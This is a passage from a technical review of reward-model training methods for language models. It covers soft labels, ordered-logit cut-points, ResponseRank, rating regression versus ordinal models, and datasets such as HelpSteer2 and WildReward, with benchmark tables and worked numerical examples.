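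The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so its expected value depends only on the average of Z. Any two scales that meet the condition therefore have the same expected loss and the same best reward model. Individual labels can be far off as long as their errors cancel on average. Liu and colleagues compare this to a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

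Scales that meet the condition still differ in how much data they need. Drawing 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise turns a label of 0.8 into a pairwise label with the same average but more noise. Liu and colleagues use this idea to prove that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter guarantee that the loss on new data will be close to the training loss.

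One five-level label can be worth about 12 pairwise choices. Suppose 73% of people would choose A over B. Pairwise labels then have a variance of 0.197. If people may also answer "same", the condition holds when 54% say "same" and 46% say A is better, and the variance falls to 0.062. With five labels of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the condition holds when 77% give 0.8 and 23% give 0.5, and the variance is 0.016, about a twelfth of the pairwise variance. Under the ordered logit, one five-category grade was worth only 1.57 pairwise choices.

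The two figures differ because the annotators behave differently. In Liu and colleagues' construction, 27% would choose B if they had to pick, but no one says B is better once there are intermediate labels. Their condition also allows other patterns of answers, with more disagreement and a smaller gain. But if people grade as the ordered logit describes, no fixed set of labels that distinguishes grades of preference can meet the condition at every gap. In the five-category example, labels of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would give a gap of 0.69 instead of 1. The closest symmetric labels are 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, which ignore the difference between "slightly" and "much" better and give a gap of 0.94.

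### Tests of finer labels and ties

Liu and colleagues tested their method on an existing dataset of 80,000 pairs. They used a large reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, to assign each pair a probability, and drew labels at four levels of detail so that all four met the condition exactly. They fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, five times for each kind of label. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs in which the better response is known.

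| Labels | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Pairwise choice | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

Adding a single middle label accounts for most of the improvement on RewardBench, raising accuracy by over three points for both models. Going from three levels to five added less than one point for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. The simulated three-level labels never favour the less popular response, whereas the pairwise labels do whenever the random draw goes against the majority. The experiment therefore confirms that cleaner labels help, but human annotators who can answer "same" will still sometimes prefer the wrong response.

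A second experiment varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties raised accuracy on the same dataset from 92.2% to 93.4% for Llama and from 93.6% to 94.7% for Gemma. On RewardBench, Gemma rose from 83.2% to 84.9% with a quarter of ties but fell slightly below its original score with half or three quarters, while Llama did best with three quarters. Both models failed when trained only on ties, because a constant reward fits such data perfectly.

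The ties had a much clearer effect on the size of the gaps. Liu and colleagues measured the average loss against the exact probabilities. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.69 on this measure. Without ties, Llama scored 1.04 and Gemma 6.48, so both were far too confident, even though they ordered over 92% of pairs correctly. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60.

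Liu and colleagues also argue against the Rao-Kupper model because developers must tune its extra parameter, and more grades would require more parameters. This objection is much weaker now that Afsharrad and colleagues have trained the cut-points together with the network.

### Strength of preference or share of people

Liu and colleagues propose changing the instructions to annotators so that real grades fit the condition. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population think the first response is better, and "slightly worse" that 25% do. The loss could then use these percentages directly.

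Asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer is different from asking which answer they prefer. The strength of a person's preference can differ greatly from the share of people who agree with it. If two stain-removal answers are identical except that one has a spelling mistake, almost everyone will prefer the correct one, but only slightly. If two answers take opposite sides on a divisive political question, half the annotators may call the first much better and the other half much worse. The Bradley-Terry gap is large in the first case and zero in the second because it measures how consistently people choose, not how strongly they feel.

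The instructions for HelpSteer2-Preference define grades by the kind of fault. Wang and colleagues told annotators to use "much better" when only one answer is correct, and "slightly better" for minor differences in clarity or formatting. Annotators were to prefer the shorter response if the two were otherwise tied. Annotators who follow that last rule will agree almost unanimously on a response that is only slightly better, so a soft label of 0.75 would be far too low.

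Cleaning this dataset removes most of the remaining information about agreement. Wang and colleagues averaged three grades for each pair, and these could differ by at most two points. Since the form had no zero, annotators within this limit could favor different responses only by giving grades of −1 and 1. The average of such grades always rounds to zero, and Wang and colleagues excluded pairs that averaged to zero. In every pair left for training, the annotators whose grades counted had therefore all preferred the same response, so the remaining grades describe how large the difference was, not how many annotators agreed on the preference.

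The proposed wording would make grades easier to interpret, but it relies on annotators to predict other people's opinions. Their errors cancel only if they are as likely to guess too high as too low. If people tend to overestimate how many others share their view, the labels will be too extreme. A developer could check this by collecting grades under the new wording for a few hundred pairs, along with many forced choices on each pair. If the grades are accurate, about 75% of the choices on the "slightly better" pairs should go to the preferred response.

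### ResponseRank

*ResponseRank* infers strength of preference from any signal that tends to rise or fall with it, such as how quickly a person answered. It uses only the order of the signal's values and assigns no numbers to grades. The values have to be comparable only within a group, such as one annotator's judgements, so a slow reader's times are never compared with a fast reader's.

Within each group, the method ranks the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and puts an artificial item with a score of 0 at the end. It then fits the Plackett-Luce model to this ranking, using the utility gap of each comparison in place of the utility of a response. Suppose an annotator chooses A over C in two seconds and A over B in five. If the reward model gives gaps of 2 and 1, the ranking has a probability of 0.486, the same as the ranking A, B, C earlier. The artificial item penalises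 negative gaps, which occur when the reward model gives the preferred response the lower reward. When a group has only one comparison, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss.

Like the margin loss, this loss is not a full probability model of the judgements. Two comparisons have eight possible results, since either response can win each comparison and either preference can be the stronger. If both gaps are zero, the method gives each result a probability of 1/6, so the probabilities add up to 1.33 instead of 1. The method's advantage is that it needs no constants or shared cut-points. A developer could use it for HelpSteer3-Preference, where the two vendors' annotators used the grades differently, by ranking comparisons only within each vendor or annotator.

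In simulations with artificial response times, where each group had a different overall speed, *ResponseRank* matched the accuracy of Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. A competing method that assumed a fixed formula linking time to utility gap did worse than Bradley-Terry here because it ignored the differences in speed. Shuffling the times made *ResponseRank* much less accurate, so most of the benefit came from the information in the response times.

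The next experiment used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each comparison and marked their preference as slight or clear. Each method was run 30 times and tested on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry, and it matched the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the annotators' stated preference strength raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Response times did not help. Annotators had to fill in several other fields for each comparison, which may have obscured how long they spent choosing.

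This suggests that agreement is the more useful signal, but the comparison with stated strength isn't quite fair, because agreement combines four people's judgements, while each statement of strength comes from one person and has only two levels. Collecting four judgements per pair is expensive, and a developer who pays for them could use the share of votes directly as a soft label. The main comparison did not include this simpler method, so it's unclear how much the ranking improves on it.

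### Shortcuts against learned cut-points

Afsharrad and colleagues compared all three shortcuts with ordinal regression. They trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The ordinal methods were ordered logit with symmetric cut-points, ordered logit with free cut-points, and the all-threshold loss. The table gives overall scores in percent.

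| Benchmark and training data | Base model | Margin | Weight | Soft label | Symmetric cut-points | Free cut-points | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2 | Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| | Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| | Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3 | Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
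| | Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| | Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2 | Llama | 65.7 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| | Mistral | 60.7 | 63.0 | 53.5 | 64.7 | 58.0 | 60.1 |
| | Zephyr | 62.5 | 60.5 | 62.7 | 63.7 | 57.3 | 61.4 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3 | Llama | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 66.6 | 64.8 |
| | Mistral | 62.0 | 58.4 | 58.3 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 56.5 |
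| | Zephyr | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 | 61.5 | 56.3 | 55.3 |

The symmetric ordered logit scores best in seven of the twelve rows, one of the shortcuts in four, and the all-threshold loss in one. On RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, Mistral did best with weights and Zephyr with soft labels. Averaged over all rows, the symmetric ordered logit scores 71.1%, weights 69.4%, margins 69.1% and soft labels 66.8%. But the other two ordinal methods average 67.6% and 68.0%, below both weights and margins, so learning the cut-points does not by itself explain the symmetric ordered logit's lead.

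Each score comes from a single random seed, so chance could account for much of the variation. The model with free cut-points can represent every solution of the symmetric model, yet it scores 3.5 points lower on average. Either its training is unstable or scores vary by several points from run to run. Either way, the symmetric model's lead of about two points over weights and margins is weak evidence that it is better. The symmetric ordered logit is still a reasonable first choice, because it did well overall and the developer doesn't have to choose constants, but a team that already uses weights has little reason to expect a large improvement from switching.

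### Error sizes and predicted grades

Afsharrad and colleagues also compared the symmetric ordered logit with plain Bradley-Terry, using Llama trained on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the ordinal model put the wrong response ahead in 282 pairs and Bradley-Terry in 433. The average size of these errors differed much more, at 0.501 for the ordinal model and 3.827 for Bradley-Terry, and the largest errors were 2.5 and about 20. The researchers conclude that the ordinal model errs mainly on ambiguous pairs, and with low confidence.

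Rescaling a model's rewards changes the size of its errors but not their number. The penalty on the cut-points also keeps the ordinal model's rewards small. In a similar run on HelpSteer3, held-out preferred responses had rewards of about 0 to 2 and rejected ones about −1 to −2. Bradley-Terry had no such limit. Wang and colleagues found that it overfitted HelpSteer2-Preference after one pass, while Afsharrad and colleagues trained for eight passes. Dividing every Bradley-Terry reward by eight would bring its average error below 0.5 without changing the order of any pair. A fair comparison would divide each model's errors by its typical reward gap.

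In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues examined whether developers could train with a shortcut and fit the cut-points afterwards. They froze each reward model, fitted cut-points to its reward gaps on the training pairs, and predicted the grades of 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2.

| Training loss | Exact grade | Within one level | Within one level on training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, cut-points fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 69.3% |
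| Margin, cut-points fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 77.8% |
| Soft label, cut-points fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Symmetric ordered logit | 29.7% | 72.5% | 95.7% |

Afsharrad and colleagues state that their method predicts about 85% of held-out grades within one level. That figure is for the HelpSteer3 validation data, and on the HelpSteer2 test set it is 72.5%. Always predicting 0 would be within one level about 55% of the time, because about 22% of the pairs in the full dataset have a grade of 0 and another 33% have a grade of "slightly better" in one direction or the other.

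All three shortcuts did worse than this constant guess on the test pairs, even though cut-points can always be placed so that the middle category covers nearly every pair. The networks had probably overfitted, so their reward gaps on the training pairs were a poor guide to those on new pairs. Fitting the cut-points on held-out pairs would have avoided this. The results support learning cut-points during training over fitting them on the same data afterwards, but a developer with an existing reward model should try fitting cut-points on held-out pairs before retraining the model.

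### Noisy grades

Afsharrad and colleagues also trained the symmetric ordered logit with Llama after corrupting 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the HelpSteer2 grades. One kind of noise moved each corrupted grade up or down by one level at random. With this noise, RewardBench scores were 82.8%, 82.9%, 80.8% and 84.6% respectively, compared with 84.3% for clean grades. The scores did not decline steadily as noise increased, which suggests that differences of a few points between single runs mean little.

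The researchers credit the learned cut-points with absorbing systematic bias, but the shifts were equally likely in either direction and so introduced no overall bias. The shifts also never reversed a preference, since "slightly better" became either a tie or "better". At most, they turned ties into slight preferences and changed the recorded strength of existing preferences.

Replacing grades with random ones did more damage. Scores fell to 80.4% with a quarter of the grades replaced, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three quarters and 53.2% with all of them. Three of the seven possible grades favour the wrong response, so replacing a quarter of the grades reverses about 11% of the preferences. A four-point loss from that much error is fairly small, but the researchers didn't train the shortcuts on the same corrupted grades, and the shortcuts might have lost just as little.

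## Ratings of single responses: numbers or ordered categories

A rating describes one response on its own, so a developer can train a reward model on ratings without pairing responses. The simplest method is direct regression, which treats each rating as a number and trains the model to predict it. Developers can also treat ratings as ordered categories separated by cut-points, or train the model to predict a probability for every point on the scale.

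### The noise model behind squared error

Direct regression usually minimises squared error. If the model predicts r and a person rates the response y, the loss is (y − r)². When three people rate wine-stain response A at 5, 5 and 4, the total loss is lowest when the model predicts the mean rating, 4.67.

This is maximum likelihood under a particular model of the rater. Suppose that each rating equals the response's true value r plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. The negative log-likelihood of a rating is then

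(y − r)² / (2σ²) + log σ + constant

If σ is the same for every response and rater, only the squared error depends on r, so both criteria lead to the same predictions. The model also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 4 to 5, and that a 4 means the same thing whoever gives it.

Real ratings can't follow this model exactly, because they are whole numbers with a minimum and a maximum. If a response averages 4.8 on a 1-to-5 scale and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8, the normal curve gives a 40% chance of a rating above 5. The noise can't be constant either. Ratings that average 3 have a standard deviation of 2 if half are 1s and half are 5s, but the standard deviation of ratings that average 4.8 can't exceed 0.87.

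Despite these violations, squared error still finds the average rating with enough data, whatever the shape of the noise, and uneven noise only makes the estimate less precise. Careless ratings are a bigger practical problem, because the gradient is proportional to the error. If the model predicts 4.6, a mistaken rating of 1 pulls the prediction down nine times as strongly as a rating of 5 pulls it up. In an ordered logit, the gradient from one rating never exceeds 1, however wrong the rating is.

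### A fixed zero and unit

Direct regression removes the free constants that make Bradley-Terry rewards hard to compare across prompts, because adding a constant to every reward for one prompt would make the predicted ratings less accurate. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) conclude in *HelpSteer2* that if the rewards come from regression, a response to one prompt with a reward of 4 is better than a response to another with a reward of 2, but that this isn't necessarily true of Bradley-Terry rewards.

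Ratings can be used to compare the utility of responses to different prompts only if raters apply one standard to all prompts. Someone might give a 5 to a correct one-line answer about a capital city and a 4 to an ambitious short story with a weak ending. These ratings measure how well each response did what its prompt asked, which is useful for filtering out bad responses, but they don't show that the one-line answer has more utility than the story.

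NVIDIA has trained several reward models this way. For the original dataset, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 annotators rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They rated each response independently of the others, which the researchers found easier to scale up than comparing every pair. In an earlier version of the method, a language model predicted the scores as text. The researchers replaced text prediction with a regression layer for each attribute, which worked better.

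The HelpSteer2 reward models have the same structure. A final layer converts the network's representation of a response into five numbers, and training minimises their squared error. To get a single reward, the researchers added 0.65 times helpfulness, 0.8 times correctness and 0.45 times coherence. They chose the weights that best separated better from worse responses in RewardBench. For reinforcement learning, they also subtracted the average score of the HelpSteer2 responses and divided by the standard deviation. After this change, one unit of reward no longer equalled one step on the rating form, but scores for different prompts stayed on a common scale.

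Attributes other than helpfulness may not add much. In HelpSteer2, correctness has a correlation of 0.943 with helpfulness. In later work on the same data, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench, while a model trained on all five attributes scored 92.4%.

Better data made a far larger difference. Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer. HelpSteer2 had responses from stronger models and at least three annotators per response instead of one. Its agreement score for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first round of collection to 0.791 in the final data. The team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and filtered the ratings much like the graded comparisons. In all, they discarded about half of the annotations.

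HelpSteer2 also had annotators rate the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so that the ratings would reflect any clear difference in quality. This probably made the ratings within each pair more consistent, but a response's rating could then depend on the other response, which weakens the case for comparing ratings across prompts.

### When average ratings reverse an order

An average rating can put two responses in the wrong order even with unlimited data. Suppose that each person's opinion of a response is a number on a latent scale, and that cut-points at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 turn it into a rating from 1 to 5. Opinions of response X have a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 2, while opinions of response Y have a mean of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If opinions are normally distributed, X has the higher latent mean but an average rating of about 4.0, compared with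 about 4.4 for Y.

| Rating | Response X | Response Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| 5 | 52.0% | 42.1% |
| Average | 4.02 | 4.38 |

X has the higher latent mean but the lower average rating. Every opinion above 4.5 is recorded as a 5, so extremely favourable opinions of X raise its average no more than those just above 4.5. Unfavourable opinions still lower the average, because the scale has plenty of room below. X would need a latent mean of about 5.4 to match Y's average rating. In the middle of the scale, the same difference in spread has little effect on the comparison. If the latent means were 3.2 and 3.0, the average ratings would be 3.14 and 3.00.

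Such reversals can occur only when the spreads differ, at least if all raters share the same cut-points. The average rating is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities of exceeding each cut-point. With equal spreads, a higher latent mean raises all of these probabilities and therefore the average rating.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed articles in three psychology journals and found that every article that analysed ordinal data treated the categories as numbers. They show that this can reverse the order of two groups, as in the example. It can also produce very different average ratings for groups with equal latent means, or equal averages for groups with very different latent means. Averaging several rating questions doesn't solve the problem, and there is no sure way to detect it while still treating the ratings as numbers. They recommend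 an ordered probit, which can estimate a separate mean and spread for each group. When applied to the star ratings of two real films, it gave clear evidence that one film was better, while a t test gave clear evidence for the other.

The ordered probit also assumes a normal curve to infer how far above 4.5 X's supporters are, and ratings alone can't show whether the upper tail has that shape. Pairwise choices would provide some evidence, since the model predicts that 54% of people would choose X over Y. A developer might also deliberately prefer Y because 15% of people rate X 1 or 2. In that case, the average rating measures something other than the latent mean without being wrong.

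In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) suggest checking whether one response dominates the other before comparing their average ratings. One response dominates another if, for every point on the scale, at least as large a share of its ratings lies at or above that point. Its average is then at least as high under any numbering that keeps the categories in order. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, because X has more 5s but Y has more ratings of 4 or above.

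This check requires many ratings of each response, but reward-modelling datasets usually have one to five. It could still be useful for comparing two language models on a large set of prompts.

### The case for treating ratings as numbers

Some methodologists defend using averages and t tests on ratings. Their main evidence is studies, going back to the 1930s, in which standard methods gave sound conclusions even when the data were skewed or came from short ordinal scales. *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) makes a similar argument about factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions in questionnaire answers.

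The two positions can be reconciled fairly easily. If responses have similar spreads and raters use the scale in similar ways, average ratings put the responses in the right order, which is often enough for a reward model. Reversals are a risk mainly when raters are divided about a response whose average is near one end of the scale. Filtering the data also removes some of these cases. Three ratings of X would differ by more than two points 33% of the time, so a filter like the one used for HelpSteer2 would often exclude it. Three ratings of Y would almost never differ that much.

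Even when direct regression gets the order right, it may use the data less efficiently than an ordinal model. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, fitted ordered probits to human ratings of computer-generated text, then used the fitted models to simulate experiments comparing two text generators. They analysed each experiment with a linear model and an ordinal model, both allowing for differences between raters and between texts. The ordinal model was always more likely to detect a real difference, especially a small one in noisy data. With 50 texts, it did about as well as the linear model with 100.

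The simulated ratings came from an ordered probit, which favored the ordinal model because it was correctly specified. The experiments also tested for a difference between two systems, whereas a reward model has to score each response. The result is a good reason to try an ordinal loss when ratings are scarce, but it doesn't show that the loss would halve the data a reward model needs.

### Compression at the top of the scale

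Average ratings distort the distances between responses much more often than they reverse the order of responses. In the next table, every response has a spread of 1 and the cut-points are the same as before.

| Latent mean | Average rating | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | |
| 4 | 3.93 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 4.62 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 4.93 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 4.99 | 0.07 |

An improvement from 6 to 7 on the latent scale is as large as one from 3 to 4, but it raises the average rating by less than a tenth as much. A reward model trained by direct regression would give language models very little extra reward for making a good response better.

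Coherence ratings in HelpSteer2 have reached this point, averaging 3.64 out of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.65. Wang and colleagues conclude that strong models no longer find coherence difficult. A normal curve with this mean and standard deviation would put 29% of the ratings above 4. Coherence also had a final agreement score of only 0.428, perhaps in part because the responses differ so little in coherence.

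Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* that ratings near the ends of a scale often vary less than ratings in the middle. This may only be because the scale has no categories beyond its endpoints, though it can look like agreement. Responses with the same top rating may still differ in ways the form can't record.

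The HelpSteer2 team allowed for noise that shrinks near the ends of the scale in one of their training methods, which needs the probability of each rating as well as the predicted score. They divide the predicted score by 4 to get a number r between 0 and 1, then use a Beta distribution, which is confined to that range, with parameters 24r and 24(1 − r). On the original scale, the standard deviation is 0.40 for a predicted score of 2 and 0.24 for a score of 3.6. They chose 24, the sum of the two parameters, to match the training data. However, the reward model itself still learns by squared error, and two responses with the same predicted score always get the same spread, even if raters agree about one and disagree about the other.

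### Strict and lenient raters

Direct regression also assumes that all raters use the rating scale in the same way. Taylor and colleagues simulated five ways of using it. A latent value of 2.5 became a rating of 3 when the cut-points favoured low ratings, 4 when they were evenly spaced or favoured the centre, and 5 when they favoured high ratings or both ends.

If a developer assigns raters to responses at random, differences in how strictly they rate mostly add noise. These differences cause bias when some raters see only certain kinds of prompt. The reward model can then learn to give low scores to responses on a topic only because the raters who saw that topic were strict.

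The simplest remedy is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. This corrects for differences in strictness and in how widely raters spread their scores, as long as all raters see a similar mix of responses. Otherwise it can erase real differences between responses. Suppose one person rates three good responses 4, 5 and 5, and another rates three poor ones 1, 2 and 2. After standardising, the 5s and the 2s all become 0.71. Standardising also removes the scale's fixed zero and unit, since a score of zero now means average for that rater.

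A statistical model can estimate strictness and quality together. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does this for human and AI ratings of summaries, using a many-facet Rasch model. This is an adjacent-categories model, so it describes the odds between neighbouring ratings c and c + 1:

log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ(c)

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the rater, δ is the difficulty of getting a high score on the aspect being rated, and τ(c) is the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. Suppose δ is 0 and the four steps have difficulties of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A summary of quality 1 then averages 3.87 from a rater of severity 0 and 3.00 from a rater of severity 1. A worse summary, of quality 0.5, averages 3.46 from the rater of severity 0. If each rater sees only one of the summaries, the worse one can easily get the higher score.

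The model can separate a rater's severity from a response's quality only if raters are linked by responses they have both rated, or by a chain of such responses. The original HelpSteer had one annotator per response, so it had no such links. A reward model could still separate the two to some extent, because it predicts quality from the text and different annotators rate similar texts. HelpSteer2 has at least three annotators per response, which makes it much better suited to separating severity from quality.

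Severity alone can't describe a rater who avoids both ends of the scale. *VetScore* (2026), which has annotators score the potential harm of claims in AI answers to veterinary questions, gives each annotator a separate set of thresholds. Separate thresholds are more flexible but need more data. HelpSteer2 kept about 64 helpfulness ratings per annotator on average, which is few for estimating four thresholds. Taylor and colleagues instead treat raters as a sample from a population, so estimates for raters with little data move towards the group average. Their approach can also give each item its own spread, which addresses the cause of the reversal between X and Y.

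*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a many-facet model to ratings of hateful comments and uses the order of the thresholds to check the rating form. If the step from 3 to 4 is easier than the step from 2 to 3, then 3 is never the most likely rating for any item. The developer should then consider rewording that category or merging it with a neighbour.

All of these corrections can be built into reward-model training. The network's output replaces θ, and the developer fits the rater parameters along with the network, then discards them after training and keeps the network.

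### WildReward: satisfaction levels from user replies

People who chat with a language model seldom rate its responses, but their next message often shows whether they were satisfied. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) turns these messages into ordered categories, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

A language model, gpt-oss-120b, first sorts each reply into one of five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral or ambiguous, positive engagement (which includes relevant follow-up questions), and explicit satisfaction. In a sample of 10,000 replies, about 82% expressed no opinion of the response, 17% were negative, and 1% were positive.

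The researchers then relabeled a neutral reply as positive if it came within two turns of a positive one and was similar to it in meaning, which added about 12,310 positive examples. They also looked for users who had complained about a justified refusal, and corrected 572 labels. Finally, they dropped the remaining neutral replies, which left about 186,000 examples at four levels, numbered 1 to 4.

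For each response, the reward model estimates the probabilities that the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss treats each as a separate yes-or-no question, like the all-threshold loss for graded comparisons. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 and the user's reply was at level 3, the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.6 − log(1 − 0.1) = 0.72.

The final reward is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities, or 2.6 in this example. This equals the average level, since levels 1 to 4 have probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1.

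Peng and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and compared them with eight existing reward models, some as large as 70 billion. The table gives accuracy in percent. The PPE benchmark has one part based on human preferences and another based on whether answers are correct.

| Benchmark | WildReward, 8 billion | Best of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
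| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward, which was trained without any preference pairs, is well behind on RewardBench but does best on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the worse response often has a more attractive style. Peng and colleagues suggest that it does well there because real users complain about long answers that are wrong.

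However, the results depend heavily on the 572 corrected refusals. Without them, the smaller model's accuracy on prompts it should refuse fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The order of the levels is also an assumption. A follow-up question counts as positive engagement, but people also ask one when an answer was unclear.

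Peng and colleagues report that the scores are well calibrated. They fitted a logistic curve to the score gaps on half of the normal-difficulty RM-Bench pairs. On the other half, predicted and actual accuracy differed by 2.76 percentage points on average, compared with 8.81 for the reward model ArmoRM. This shows that the score gap is a good guide to confidence once rescaled, but not that one unit of the score has a fixed meaning, because the unit comes from the fitted curve.

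They also tested whether scores are comparable across prompts, using 948 held-out WildChat responses labelled positive or negative. WildReward separated the two groups much better than reward models trained with Bradley-Terry. But the test labels came from the same kind of user replies as WildReward's training data, and the other models were not trained to predict such replies. The main experiments included no model trained on the same labels with squared error, so they can't show how much of the benefit comes from the ordinal loss.

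In a final test, the researchers used the scores to choose DPO training pairs for Llama 3.1 8B. During training, the language model generated eight responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. The language model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% for pairs chosen with ArmoRM's scores.

### A distribution over scores, learned from preferences

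The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, predicts a probability distribution over ratings but learns it from pairwise choices. The researchers prompt a language model to score a response from 1 to 9, take its probabilities for the nine digits as the next token, and rescale them to add up to 1, so the model needs no separate output layer.

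For each training pair, the model then computes the probability that a score drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. For example, on a scale of 1 to 3, the chosen response might have probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the rejected one 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The chosen response scores higher if it gets 2 and the other gets 1, or if it gets 3 and the other gets 1 or 2. The probability of this is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.57, so the loss is 0.56.

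Training shifts the chosen response's distribution toward higher scores and the rejected response's toward lower ones. Moving 0.1 of the chosen response's probability from a score of 2 to a score of 3 raises its probability of winning to 0.62, because a 3 also beats a rejected response that scores 2.

The two scores are equal with probability 0.30 in this example, although annotators had to choose a winner. The loss counts equal scores as failures, so the probabilities of the two possible choices sum to only 0.70. Training can therefore lower the loss just by making ties less likely, whatever the annotators think.

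The paper presents the width of a distribution as a measure of uncertainty, and suggests that a distribution with two peaks could represent disagreement between annotators. But pairwise choices don't determine the width. Suppose people are evenly divided between two responses. The loss is at its minimum if one response always scores 5 and the other scores 4 or 6 with equal probability. It is equally low if the second response scores 1 or 9 with equal probability. The preferences don't distinguish between such solutions, so which one the model learns must depend on what the digits originally meant to the language model.

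Preferences don't fix the overall level of the scores either, so the researchers also label individual responses "good", "normal" or "bad". They assign scores of 7 to 9 to good responses, 4 to 6 to normal ones and 1 to 3 to bad ones. If the chosen response is good and the rejected one is normal, the first version of the method maximises the probability that both scores fall in their assigned ranges. But this version treats all scores within the right range equally, so training stops pushing the two scores apart. The final version, region flooding tuning, extends the set of rewarded score combinations into a triangle, so training again pushes the scores towards the ends of their ranges.

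The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on 130,000 preference pairs. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks without the quality labels and 73.9% with them. The best earlier model in their table averaged 71.3%. On the same base model, their loss gave a modest accuracy gain of 1.1 to 2.1 points over Bradley-Terry.

The quality labels helped more with absolute judgements. When the researchers grouped scores into the three quality levels, the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points, and the share of responses assigned the correct level rose from 81% to 91%. In a test on role-playing conversations, they combined 31,000 labelled pairs with an equal number of unlabelled general pairs. The full method scored 70.2% overall, against 68.1% without the quality labels and 67.9% for Bradley-Terry with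 a margin. Labels on part of a dataset can therefore help anchor the scale, although the researchers suspect that errors in their partly AI-generated labels hurt performance on some general benchmarks.

### What averaging the categories assumes

WildReward and the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model both train on ordered categories but then average the category numbers. Averaging assumes equal steps between categories, an assumption the ordinal losses avoid during training.

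As with raw ratings, renumbering the categories can therefore change which response scores higher. Suppose WildReward gives one response a 100% chance of getting a level 3 reply, and another a 40% chance of level 2 and a 60% chance of level 4. The second response scores higher, 3.2 to 3.0, but it would score lower if the developer assigned positive engagement the number 3.5 instead of 3.

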